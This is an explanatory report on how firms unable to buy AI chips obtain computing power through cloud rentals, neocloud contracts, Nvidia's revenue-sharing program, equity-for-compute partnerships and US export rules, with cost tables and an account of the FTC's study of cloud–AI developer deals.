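# How firms that cannot buy AI chips get computing power through licenses, rentals and partnerships

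## Why some firms cannot buy AI chips, and what they can do instead

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers need these chips both to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers over a large body of data, and to run the finished model for users, which is called inference. Compute is the industry's term for the computing power these chips supply. A single leading chip sells for $30,000 or more, and the developers of the most capable models use tens of thousands of chips.

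Many firms that want computing power cannot buy AI chips. Some lack the money, some are waiting behind larger customers, and some are headquartered in countries to which US law restricts chip sales. These firms rent chips, trade shares or revenue for capacity, license a chip design and have a factory make it, or apply for time on a public or shared machine. Large firms do this too. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, run mostly on chips owned by other companies.

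### From chip designer to user

Nvidia designs chips but leaves the manufacturing to others. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists two foundries, which are factories that make chips to other firms' designs, as suppliers of its silicon wafers: Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung. Each wafer yields multiple logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung sell Nvidia memory, including high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the logic die and feeds it data. Advanced packaging then joins dies and memory into one module, mostly using TSMC's chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS) process. Contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble and test the products.

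Server makers mount the modules in machines with ordinary processors and networking equipment, and a data center owner installs the machines and supplies power and cooling. The largest owners, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Some firms own their servers but rent the floor space and power, which Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* calls colocation. The final user may be the data center's owner, an AI developer that rents from the owner, or a customer of that developer.

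AI chips take months to make and install. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that a foundry makes the logic die about 16 weeks before the chip ships and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. Installation adds weeks or months. When demand rises suddenly, manufacturers therefore cannot supply extra chips in the same quarter, however much buyers offer.

Most of the money from a sale stays with the designer. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates the cost of one chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. About $2,900 goes to memory makers, $1,100 to packaging and $900 to the logic die. Another $1,000 or so covers modules that fail in packaging, since a failure ruins the die and the memory inside, and the rest pays for the board, power parts and testing. Nvidia sells the chip for $30,000 to $40,000,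 which implies a gross margin of about 80%. Nvidia does not disclose these figures, so Epoch AI modeled them from public reports, leaving out research and development. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's actual margin is probably lower because most of the chips are sold inside larger systems.

After the sale of a chip, the data center owner earns the rent. In late November 2026 SpaceX, which has owned large data centers since it bought the AI company xAI, was asking $10 to $12 an hour for each Blackwell chip in its smaller clusters, according to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. At $10 an hour, a $35,000 chip in constant use would earn back its price in 3,500 hours, or a little under five months. The owner must also pay for the server, network, building and electricity, so recovering the full cost takes longer.

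Few firms can do the middle steps. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at about 90%, and three companies make all the HBM. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together consumed over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Phone and computer chips use the same logic production lines, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes logic wafers as also in tight supply since 2023, so the other 88% was not necessarily available for AI chips. Still, these shares suggest that packaging and memory limited AI chip production that year. Epoch AI also estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the four designers' spending on components between early 2024 and late 2025.

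### Two measures of chip performance

Chips differ so much in speed that counting them is a poor measure of their computing power. Researchers often convert them to H100-equivalents, which express a chip's speed as a multiple of the speed of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* takes the most 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides that by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips. Bit length is the size of the numbers in the calculation, and shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s amount to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

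US export law uses a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which applies to a single chip. The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The bureau, BIS for short, is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. Its formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

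MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations (multiply two numbers and add a third), in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because the multiplication and the addition are usually counted as two operations on datasheets. The H100's datasheet lists about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure is already 2 × MacTOPS, so entering it as MacTOPS would double the result. The correct TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, or about 15,800.

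The main control covers data center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which is less than a third of the H100's. It also covers data center chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density, roughly TPP per unit of chip area, is at least 5.92. Without the second test, a designer could split one restricted chip into several small unrestricted ones.

H100-equivalents and TPP both measure a chip's peak arithmetic speed, but not how fast it can fetch data from memory or exchange data with other chips. This omission mattered with the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the US export limits. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China, as well as any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth.

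### Three obstacles to buying

Lack of capital is the simplest obstacle. A thousand B200 chips cost $30 million to $40 million, not including servers, and a firm without profits or collateral may be unable to borrow the money. Renting spreads the cost, but the firm still needs credit. Tunguz (2026), an investor, reported in April that CoreWeave had raised its prices by 20% and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three. At his market rate for Blackwell chips, $4.08 an hour, renting a thousand chips for three years comes to about $107 million. Hourly rates later in the year were well above $4.08.

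Some firms can afford AI chips but cannot get them, because suppliers choose whom to serve when chips are scarce and tend to favor customers who order early and in bulk. Axios reports that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon preorder Nvidia chips years ahead. Cloud companies in turn keep chips for their own use and for large customers. Digital Today, citing The Information, describes shortages even among startups backed by Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and other major venture capital firms. Clark, Woo and colleagues (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* that by October 2026 venture firms were using access to chips to attract startups.

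This obstacle can shrink quickly. A few weeks after the Journal's report, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters by 20% to 35%, and an index of rental deals for Nvidia's B300 fell 24% from its mid-October level, though Parekh also shows B200 rents still well above those of late August. According to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers say that some startups are quietly trying to offload servers they had rented. It is too early to tell whether the shortage has ended or only paused. Either way, JPMorgan estimated in June that chip shipments would grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

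US export law can prevent a firm from buying AI chips even when a seller is willing. An exporter needs a US license to send a chip above the total processing performance (TPP) threshold to China or any other member of Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. It also needs a license to sell such a chip anywhere in the world if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would deny these applications. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) introduced case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP under 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, including Nvidia's H200. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay any US customer's order and that shipments to China will not exceed half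 of those to US users. The presumption of denial still applies to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia.

A license to export chips does not always lead to sales. In February 2026 the US government allowed Nvidia to ship small amounts of its H200 chip to specific customers in China. When Nvidia published its *2026 Annual Report*, it had earned nothing under the license and did not know whether China would let the chips in. Each chip has to pass through the United States for inspection and incurs a 25% tariff on the way. The Chinese government has also discouraged Chinese companies from buying any of Nvidia's data center products.

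### What a purchase bundles together

A firm that pays cash for chips and installs them in its own data center owns them, so it can sell them or borrow against them. It can also use them, decide who else may use them, and cut those users off. The alternatives to buying divide these rights among different parties.

Much of the AI industry already uses chips that other companies own. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and that Anthropic gets its compute mainly from Amazon and Google. Tables of chip ownership list all of that capacity under the cloud companies, so readers can learn little from them about who trains models on it.

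Control over who gets chips also matters within companies. Google divides its chips among Google DeepMind (its AI laboratory), its other products and its cloud customers. In 2024 it paid $2.7 billion to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Clark and colleagues report that less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favor of another project, and that he left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. A firm can also allocate chips it does not own. Microsoft, for example, rents some capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers.

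Whether a provider can cut off a customer depends on the contract. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and Google, which both compete with its AI business, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. The short notice also helps customers when prices fall. Anthropic has decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, so SpaceX must now find another customer for them.

Buying chips does not always give a firm full rights over them either. A firm that borrows against its chips gives the lender a claim on them. In an early example, CoreWeave raised $2.3 billion in debt with its H100s as collateral, according to a 2023 AI Now Institute primer on compute. Governments can also keep some control over who uses the chips. Under the January 2026 rule, a Chinese buyer of H200s must screen remote users, and the exporter must give BIS a list of those in China and several other countries.

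### The routes around a purchase

The table sets out what each route costs a firm, what the firm receives, and how far the route gets it past each obstacle.

| Route | The firm gives | The firm gets | Lack of capital | Allocation | Export law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental | An hourly fee or a fixed-term commitment | Use of chips that a cloud company owns | Helps, if the firm can carry the contract | Helps in part; clouds also favor large customers | Helps only where the law leaves remote access open |
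| Compute for equity or revenue | Shares, part of its revenue, or a promise to use one supplier | Capacity or credits, sometimes with priority | Helps | Helps, if the partner has chips to spare | No help |
| Design license | A fee and often a royalty per chip, plus development and manufacturing costs | Its own chip | No help; needs more capital | Helps in part; the firm still needs a foundry, packaging and memory | Helps in part; the law also binds foundries |
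| Public or pooled capacity | An application or a contribution, and acceptance of limits on use | A share of time on a common machine | Helps | Helps with modest amounts | No help with chips that the law covers |

Export law has the fewest ways around it. Chinese firms long relied on renting chips in other countries, but a US rule of November 2026 now restricts that. A firm can license a chip design instead of buying a finished chip, but a foundry must still make the chip. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is subject to export controls unless specific evidence shows otherwise.

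A design license also helps less with scarcity than it might seem to. Jon Peddie Research, a firm that follows the chip industry, points out that hyperscalers hold multi-year contracts with foundries, priority in packaging and supply agreements for HBM, and that start-up chip companies get whatever capacity remains. A new designer no longer has to wait for Nvidia's chips but has to wait for manufacturing capacity at TSMC, where Nvidia is one of the customers ahead of it.

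Firms also move between renting and buying as conditions change. A group of startups built their business on leasing capacity from cloud companies and reselling it, without owning chips. In November 2026, The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported that these startups were finding it harder to get enough capacity for their customers, and that some had begun to buy chips.

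## Renting capacity from cloud companies

A firm that rents AI chips loads its software and data onto a cloud company's machines over a network and pays by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour). The cloud company runs and repairs the machines. Hyperscalers, neoclouds and resellers such as Runpod all sell capacity this way. Runpod reached a valuation of $1 billion in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (2026).

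### How a rental contract works

On-demand rental is the simplest form. The customer opens an account, picks a type of chip, starts a machine and stops it when the work ends. Neither side commits to future rentals, so the customer may find no chips free the next time. Some cloud companies also sell interruptible capacity at a discount. They can take those machines back at short notice, so customers have to save their work often.

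Advertised prices overstate what many customers pay. In mid-October, the median advertised price to rent an H100 was $3.53 an hour across 36 listings, while an index of neocloud transactions stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Negotiated discounts probably explain part of the gap, and small customers are less likely to get them.

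Firms that need many chips for months or years reserve them under a contract that fixes the chip model, quantity, location, start date, term and price. Capital Brief's *Sharon AI shares surge on USD1.25b GPU cloud deal, Canva customer reveal* describes one such contract. Sharon AI, an Australian neocloud, agreed to supply ESDS, an Indian cloud company, with about 8,200 Nvidia B300s and 17.8 petabytes of storage for five years. The price was $1.25 billion, or about $3.48 per chip-hour with the storage included.

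Cloud companies want protection against a customer that stops paying, because they buy the chips before the rent comes in. ESDS had to provide $140 million in letters of credit or similar bank security, which is almost seven months' rent. Other contracts require the customer to prepay part of the rent, which helps the cloud company buy the chips. But if the cloud company fails before it delivers, the customer may have to claim its money back alongside the other creditors.

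The contract also sets a delivery date, which for ESDS was September 16, 2026. Once the servers are running, the customer usually tests and formally accepts them before regular payments begin. Sharon AI reports in *SharonAI Announces Delivery And Customer Acceptance Of An Initial AI Cloud Deployment* that a customer had accepted the first phase of a five-year contract worth about $950 million. That acceptance released cash security from escrow. The remaining clusters were to follow over several months, with revenue starting in stages.

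The customer normally pays for every hour of the term, whether or not it uses the chips, an arrangement lawyers call take-or-pay. A customer that paid $3.48 an hour and used its chips half the time would in effect pay $6.96 for each hour of use. Cloud companies insist on this arrangement because their own loan payments stay the same when a customer's chips sit idle.

Most contracts include a service guarantee, usually that the machines will work for a minimum share of each month. A guarantee of 99% still allows 7.2 hours of failure in a 30-day month. If the cloud company misses the target, it usually credits the customer's next bill, but the credit does not cover the value of the lost work. That loss can be large in training, because a job running on thousands of chips may stop and restart from its last saved copy when one chip fails. Customers with large training runs therefore also negotiate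 for spare machines and fast repairs.

A fixed-term contract typically lets the customer leave early only if the cloud company commits a serious breach, such as missing a delivery deadline or having repeated outages. The cloud company can cut off a customer that does not pay. By contrast, either side can end SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google on 90 days' notice. A customer with a stricter contract and too much capacity has to keep paying or, if the contract allows it, sublet the chips.

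### Colocation

Colocation, where the customer installs its own chips in rented space, helps firms that have chips but no suitable building, so it does little for a firm that cannot buy chips. Axios reports that demand for dense power and liquid cooling is pushing some companies to use colocation instead of building their own data centers.

Neoclouds often rent space in another company's data center and rent out the chips they install there. Sharon AI, for example, is installing the chips for ESDS in a data center that belongs to another Australian company, NEXTDC. A neocloud's customer may therefore depend on both the neocloud and the data center's owner to keep its machines running.

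### The cost of an owned chip-hour

To compare renting with buying, a firm can estimate what each useful hour on its own chip would cost:

cost per used hour = K / (8760 × L × u) + o

K is the cost of the chip plus its share of the server and network costs. L is the number of years the chip stays useful, u is the share of hours in those years when it does useful work, and o is the running cost per used hour. The figure 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

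Suppose K is $50,000 and L is four years. The capital cost, the first term of the formula, is then about $1.78 an hour at 80% use and $4.76 at 30%. The hourly cost is higher at 30% use because the firm spreads the same purchase price over far fewer hours.

Running costs are smaller. Sharon AI plans up to 40,000 chips on a 72-megawatt site, which allows 1.8 kilowatts per chip. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about 18 cents per chip per hour. Staff, space and repairs cost more than that. The table below assumes $1 an hour for all running costs. It compares an owned chip with a reservation at the ESDS price and hourly rental at $9.52. The $9.52 is the late-November price of a B200 in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which lists the B300 at $10.85.

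| Share of hours used | Owned chip, capital part only | Owned chip with running costs | Reserved at $3.48, paid whether used or not | Hourly rental at $9.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.43 | $2.43 | $3.48 | $9.52 |
| 80% | $1.78 | $2.78 | $4.35 | $9.52 |
| 50% | $2.85 | $3.85 | $6.96 | $9.52 |
| 30% | $4.76 | $5.76 | $11.60 | $9.52 |
| 15% | $9.51 | $10.51 | $23.20 | $9.52 |

Hourly rental is the only option whose cost per useful hour does not rise when the firm has little work for its chips. It now costs less than owning if the firm would use its chips less than about 17% of the time. In April, when Tunguz put the market rate for Blackwell chips at $4.08, the break-even point was about 46%. The rise in rents over 2026 has made buying attractive to firms that would once have rented.

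With a reservation, however, the customer pays for idle hours just as an owner does, so low use is no reason to prefer a reservation to a purchase. In this example the reservation costs more than owning at every level of use. The customer pays the difference to avoid having to raise the money for a purchase, and to have the cloud company handle construction and repairs and bear the risk that the chip loses its value early.

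The formula also leaves out interest. At 80% use, the capital part rises from $1.78 to about $2.25 if the buyer borrows the $50,000 at 10% and repays it over four years. If newer chips make this one uncompetitive after two years, the capital part doubles from $1.78 to $3.57, even without interest.

Renting has the clearest cost advantage for short projects. At $9.52 per chip per hour, renting a thousand B200s for three months costs about $21 million, while buying them costs $50 million. Buying would be cheaper only if the firm could resell the chips afterwards for more than about $31 million. For continuous work, buying would pay for itself in about eight months at the same rental rate. Many firms rent for longer than that because they cannot buy the chips.

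The comparison depends heavily on when a firm signs. The ESDS price is about a third of the November price for the same chip. Long contracts usually cost less per hour, but Sharon AI also signed the ESDS contract before rents rose in the autumn. A firm that signs a long contract when rents are near a peak keeps paying the high price after they fall.

### How neoclouds finance their chips

A neocloud usually signs up customers first and borrows against their contracts. Lenders look at how much rent the customers have promised and whether they are likely to pay it. A five-year commitment from a hyperscaler is good security, and much better than the same commitment from a two-year-old startup, which may not exist in five years.

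Startups therefore have trouble renting for much the same reason they have trouble buying. A neocloud may be willing to serve them, but its bank will not lend against their commitments. When Nvidia announced a new financing program in July 2026, it said that even long-term commitments from emerging AI companies had not been enough to secure financing.

Neoclouds also raise money by selling shares and convertible debt, which lenders can exchange for shares. Sharon AI announced a $1.6 billion placement of about $900 million in shares and share warrants and $700 million in convertible debt. Nvidia has also invested in some neoclouds, including CoreWeave and Nebius, in which it holds stakes.

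### Nvidia's revenue-sharing and credit-support program

Under the July program, Nvidia financially supports selected neoclouds, which it calls AI clouds, and takes a share of their rental revenue. The neoclouds are meant to serve startups, model builders, research organizations and other customers that could not finance large amounts of capacity themselves. Nvidia's examples of such customers include Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI, which help other businesses run AI models. Quartz reports that the offer to startups also includes token credits, which give them some computing without upfront payment.

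The neocloud still buys the chips, and Nvidia books the sale as usual. Nvidia supports the neocloud through a second contract, in which it commits to rent capacity from the neocloud, typically for six years, according to its filing for the quarter to July 26 (Nvidia, 2026). The neocloud can withdraw the capacity from Nvidia and rent it to a customer who will pay more. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers use the capacity, or as Nvidia uses it for its own research. When certain criteria are met, Nvidia receives part of the revenue from the other customers. In some agreements, this sharing starts once revenue passes a set threshold, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia's Neocloud Deals Link Capacity Purchases to Revenue Sharing* (2026).

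An example with invented numbers shows how the two contracts work together. Suppose Nvidia commits to pay $3 per chip-hour and a startup offers $4. The neocloud rents to the startup. If the agreement gives Nvidia a fifth of revenue above $3.50, Nvidia earns 10 cents an hour and the neocloud keeps $3.90. If the startup later fails and the best remaining offer is $2, the neocloud can rent the chips to Nvidia for $3 instead. A bank can therefore lend against $3 an hour from Nvidia rather than rely on the startup's credit.

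The first two partners, Sharon AI and Firmus, are both Australian. Sharon AI signed for six years and plans to deploy up to 40,000 GB300 chips in 72 megawatts of new data center capacity in Australia. Firmus's partnership runs through 2034, and the company is building a 360-megawatt campus in Batam, Indonesia, for up to 170,000 Nvidia chips. Quartz (2026) reports that the campus is due to open in the first quarter of 2027, and Firmus expects the chips to arrive through 2027 and 2028.

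Firmus also expects customers to pay $25 billion to $30 billion under committed agreements in the first six years. If all 170,000 chips ran from the first day, they would pay $2.80 to $3.36 per chip-hour. The true rate must be higher, since many of the chips will arrive later. Even so, the estimate suggests these customers will pay far less than the short-term rents of November 2026.

Nvidia gains recurring income and a broader set of buyers. *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers* (Chen, 2026) describes the program as a way for Nvidia to depend less on hyperscalers, which accounted for 55% of its data center revenue in the quarter to July. Some hyperscalers also design chips that compete with Nvidia's, whereas neoclouds must buy from Nvidia to take part in the program.

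In return, Nvidia takes on risk. A company filing shows that by July 26 it had committed $36 billion to such agreements, so The Next Web oversimplified when it wrote earlier that month that the model kept the exposure on the neoclouds' balance sheets and off Nvidia's books. The payments start in fiscal 2028, which begins around the end of January 2027, and peak at $8 billion the year after. The $36 billion equals about five weeks of Nvidia's revenue, so Nvidia could absorb the loss if no other customers came. But if demand slumped, Nvidia would at the same time sell fewer chips, earn less from revenue sharing and have to pay for more of the capacity itself.

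In August the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had paused some of the program's deals. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* includes Nvidia's reply that the program was still in place and continued to evolve, which does not rule out a pause in particular deals. According to the Journal's sources, Nvidia had told some neoclouds that they could rent out the chips only to customers it approved. Central News Agency's account of the report adds that Nvidia wanted the capacity spread over several smaller AI companies, while some neoclouds wanted to choose their own customers. Some Nvidia employees also worried that the program would attract antitrust regulators.

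The dispute arises because neoclouds and Nvidia want different things. A neocloud would often rather rent a whole site to one large customer, because that is simpler to serve and easier to borrow against. Nvidia wants many customers who depend on its chips. If Nvidia enforces its preference, small firms get capacity that would otherwise go to a large one, but Nvidia also gains a say over which small firms get it.

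Reports of the program's size often mix it with other commitments. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* counted up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and similar commitments, plus more than $7 billion in investments, as Dina (2026), in *Huang*, relates. The first figure matches the sum of four items in Nvidia's filing:

- $105 billion in guarantees for a data center campus in Ohio that OpenAI will lease
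- $36 billion in agreements to rent capacity from neoclouds
- $20 billion in data center leases that Nvidia expects to pass on to other companies
- $3.5 billion in guarantees of neoclouds' own leases

Almost two-thirds of the total supports a single large developer, which in return uses Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively at the site. Only the second item belongs to the program for startups.

Nvidia has since become more cautious. In November its finance chief, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was looking hard at which kinds of companies to help with financing. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) points out that a stricter policy could tighten credit for the neoclouds and AI developers that rely on Nvidia's backing.

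### What limits rental for small firms

Neoclouds sell much of their capacity before they build it. Sharon AI had customer contracts for 116 of its 132 megawatts when it announced a $1.32 billion deal with an AI lab, but it did not expect to finish installing its chips until mid-2027. A startup that needs chips next month has to choose from the remaining capacity or wait for another customer to leave.

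Small firms also compete with the largest technology companies for rented chips. Meta owns most of its data centers and is one of Nvidia's biggest customers, but Axios reports that it is moving toward more leasing. Meta also reportedly rents TPUs from Google, which long offered them only through its own cloud. Renting them makes Meta less dependent on Nvidia. Nvidia lists hyperscalers' use of neoclouds as one reason its sales to that part of the market grew 25% in one quarter.

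Minimum rental sizes exclude other customers. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 chips that work as one unit. A cloud company can divide a rack among several customers, but it may prefer to rent out whole racks or groups of racks. At the B300's November price of $10.85 per chip per hour, one rack would cost about $6.8 million a year. A long minimum term multiplies that cost, and the customer may also need bank security. Resellers can split a large reservation into smaller, shorter rentals at a markup.

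Large training runs also need a fast network between the chips, which many small rentals lack. In one common training method, each chip holds a copy of the model and works on a different part of the data. After every step, the chips must combine their results to keep the copies identical. For a model with 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), stored at two bytes each, each chip's results take up 20 gigabytes. A standard way of combining them requires each chip to send about 40 gigabytes per step.

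Transferring 40 gigabytes takes 0.8 seconds over a link of 400 gigabits per second for each chip, which is typical of clusters built for training, and 32 seconds over an ordinary link of 10 gigabits per second. If the calculation between transfers takes two seconds, chips on the slow network would spend most of their time waiting. Engineers can compress the data, send it less often or transfer it during the calculation, but these methods only reduce the problem. A firm therefore cannot assemble a good training cluster by renting a few chips from each of many providers. Inference is easier to spread out, because separate machines can answer separate users.

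A customer also risks its cloud company running out of money. Firmus canceled its stock market listing in October 2026 after struggling to attract global investors. Dina reports that Firmus had hoped to raise as much as $5.5 billion, and that Nvidia, already a shareholder, was discussing investing hundreds of millions of dollars more. At $50,000 per chip, the hardware for the full Batam campus would cost about $8.5 billion, so Firmus would have needed other funds even if the listing had succeeded.

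If a neocloud cannot pay for its chips, it may deliver them late or not at all. If it defaults after delivery, its lenders may take over the chips, and customers could then lose access or have to negotiate with a new owner. A large developer can limit the damage by renting from several cloud companies, but a startup that has put most of its money into one reservation may have no second supplier.

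## Compute in exchange for equity, revenue or exclusivity

A developer that cannot pay for the compute it needs can sometimes get it from an investor that owns data centers. The investor, usually a hyperscaler, buys shares in the developer, and the developer agrees to spend a large sum on the investor's cloud. Unlike a bank, the investor can accept the risk that the developer fails, because its shares gain value if the developer succeeds. The investor may also ask for part of the developer's revenue, rights to its models, or a promise to buy compute nowhere else. OpenAI grew through such deals with Microsoft, and Anthropic through deals with Amazon and Google.

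### How the money circulates

The supplier pays for shares in the developer with cash or with credits that can be spent only on the supplier's cloud. The developer then pays for computing partly out of the investment, and the supplier records the payments as revenue. Some circular deals involve more companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that invests in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first. The paper says that such cycles can be signs of a healthy industry, but that companies can also use them to inflate their market value.

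Suppose a supplier pays $10 billion for 20% of a developer, and the developer commits to spend $10 billion on the supplier's cloud over four years. The supplier buys $6 billion of servers for the developer's work, writes them off evenly over the four years, and pays $0.3 billion a year for power and staff.

| Event | Supplier's books | Developer's books |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $10 billion less cash, and shares worth $10 billion | $10 billion more cash and equity |
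| Purchase of servers | $6 billion less cash, and servers worth $6 billion | No entry |
| Each year of service | $2.5 billion revenue, $1.8 billion costs, $0.7 billion operating profit | $2.5 billion expense |
| All four years | $10 billion revenue, $2.8 billion operating profit | $10 billion expense |

The supplier reports a profit of $2.8 billion on revenue of $10 billion, the same amount it invested in the developer. In cash, it has paid out $17.2 billion for shares, servers and running costs and received $10 billion. It has in effect bought a fifth of the developer with computing that cost $7.2 billion to provide. If the shares prove worthless, it writes off $10 billion, which leaves a loss of $7.2 billion after the $2.8 billion profit.

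If demand for the developer's products weakens but the developer survives, the developer bears the loss, since it owes $2.5 billion a year whether or not it uses the chips. The supplier bears more of the loss if the developer fails. Suppose the developer fails after two years and the supplier rents the servers to someone else for half the price. The supplier collects $7.5 billion in rent over the four years and ends up $9.7 billion short. Without the investment, the same servers and rents would have left it $0.3 billion ahead, although the developer might never have been able to sign the contract.

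If the developer failed because it lost its customers to a rival, the rival probably needs the chips. But if it failed because demand for AI fell everywhere, the supplier's servers lose value at the same time as its shares in the developer.

### The loop in Microsoft's accounts

According to its annual filing for the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including revenue-share payments. This was about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue. Microsoft had invested $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it promised OpenAI and held a stake of about 25%.

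One year's revenue from OpenAI was therefore about twice Microsoft's total investment to date in the company. Most of the money must have come from OpenAI's customers and other investors, so Microsoft is no longer mainly getting its own cash back. At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion, about three months of payments at that year's average rate.

Microsoft reports gains and losses on its OpenAI stake separately from the operating profit of its cloud business. It recorded a net loss of $4.8 billion in fiscal 2025 and a net gain of $6.5 billion in fiscal 2026. The gain came mainly from OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025, which changed the value of Microsoft's stake on paper.

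Spending commitments also affect a supplier's reported figures long before they become revenue. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* lists the value of commercial contracts that Microsoft has signed but not yet fulfilled. This backlog rose from $392 billion to $625 billion in the last quarter of 2025, after Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement, and reached $678 billion by June 2026. CentrumXP, a Polish technology site, puts OpenAI's commitment to buy additional Microsoft cloud services at $250 billion. This commitment probably explains most of the jump. A large part of the backlog depends on OpenAI's ability to pay.

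### The FTC study of three partnerships

The most detailed public account of these contracts is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. In January 2024, the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to answer questions and hand over internal documents. The report, published in January 2025, is based on what the companies supplied through September 2024.

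The staff blacked out many passages to protect trade secrets and often attributed a term to "at least one" partnership without saying which. They did not collect evidence from rival developers or other customers, and they did not assess whether the partnerships were legal. The amounts below come from press reports and company statements that the staff compiled.

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's cloud spending commitment |
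|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting commitments after the latest $4 billion investment |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

At least one of the cloud companies had said publicly that its investment and the developer's spending commitment were separate deals. The internal documents suggest a closer link. One company listed the large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another saw little risk because it could resell the developer's capacity or use it itself. That reasoning holds if one developer fails, but not if demand for AI chips collapses.

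An exclusivity agreement prevents a developer from renting elsewhere when its supplier runs short of computing power. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019 and built a supercomputer that only OpenAI could use. A right of first refusal is less restrictive, since the developer may go elsewhere, but only if its partner declines to provide the capacity. In January 2025, Microsoft replaced its exclusivity on OpenAI's new capacity with a right of first refusal, which it gave up that October.

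Other restrictions covered how developers sold their models. In at least one partnership, the developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good and as current as those it sold directly. It could not launch a new model on its own service first or reserve a much better one for its own customers. One cloud company also sought equal treatment on features, prices, marketing and sales commissions.

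The cloud companies received shares and part of the revenue, which was shared in several forms. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carried no voting rights, but a supplier can influence a developer in other ways. At least one contract allowed the supplier's executives to advise the developer, and at least one required advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had a nonvoting observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. One cloud company received weekly data on its partner's revenue.

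Multiple partnerships gave the cloud company access to the developer's models, source code or training methods. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation." At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Another saw its partner's technology as a stopgap until its own models were competitive, which means the developer in such a deal is helping a future rival in exchange for compute.

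Developers also tested the cloud companies' chip designs and suggested changes, which could make the chips better suited to the developers' models. At least one cloud company wanted to ensure that a major developer did not train only on a competitor's chips.

The staff were concerned that suppliers might limit other developers' access to compute and engineers, that partners would find it costly to switch suppliers, and that suppliers could use confidential information in competing products. On access, they quote a cloud company that said a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs. In 2023 one company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods. These documents show that small customers were losing out, but a general chip shortage could have caused this even without the partnerships.

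*Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, says the report's significance is uncertain under the Trump administration. Several of the contracts the report describes have also changed.

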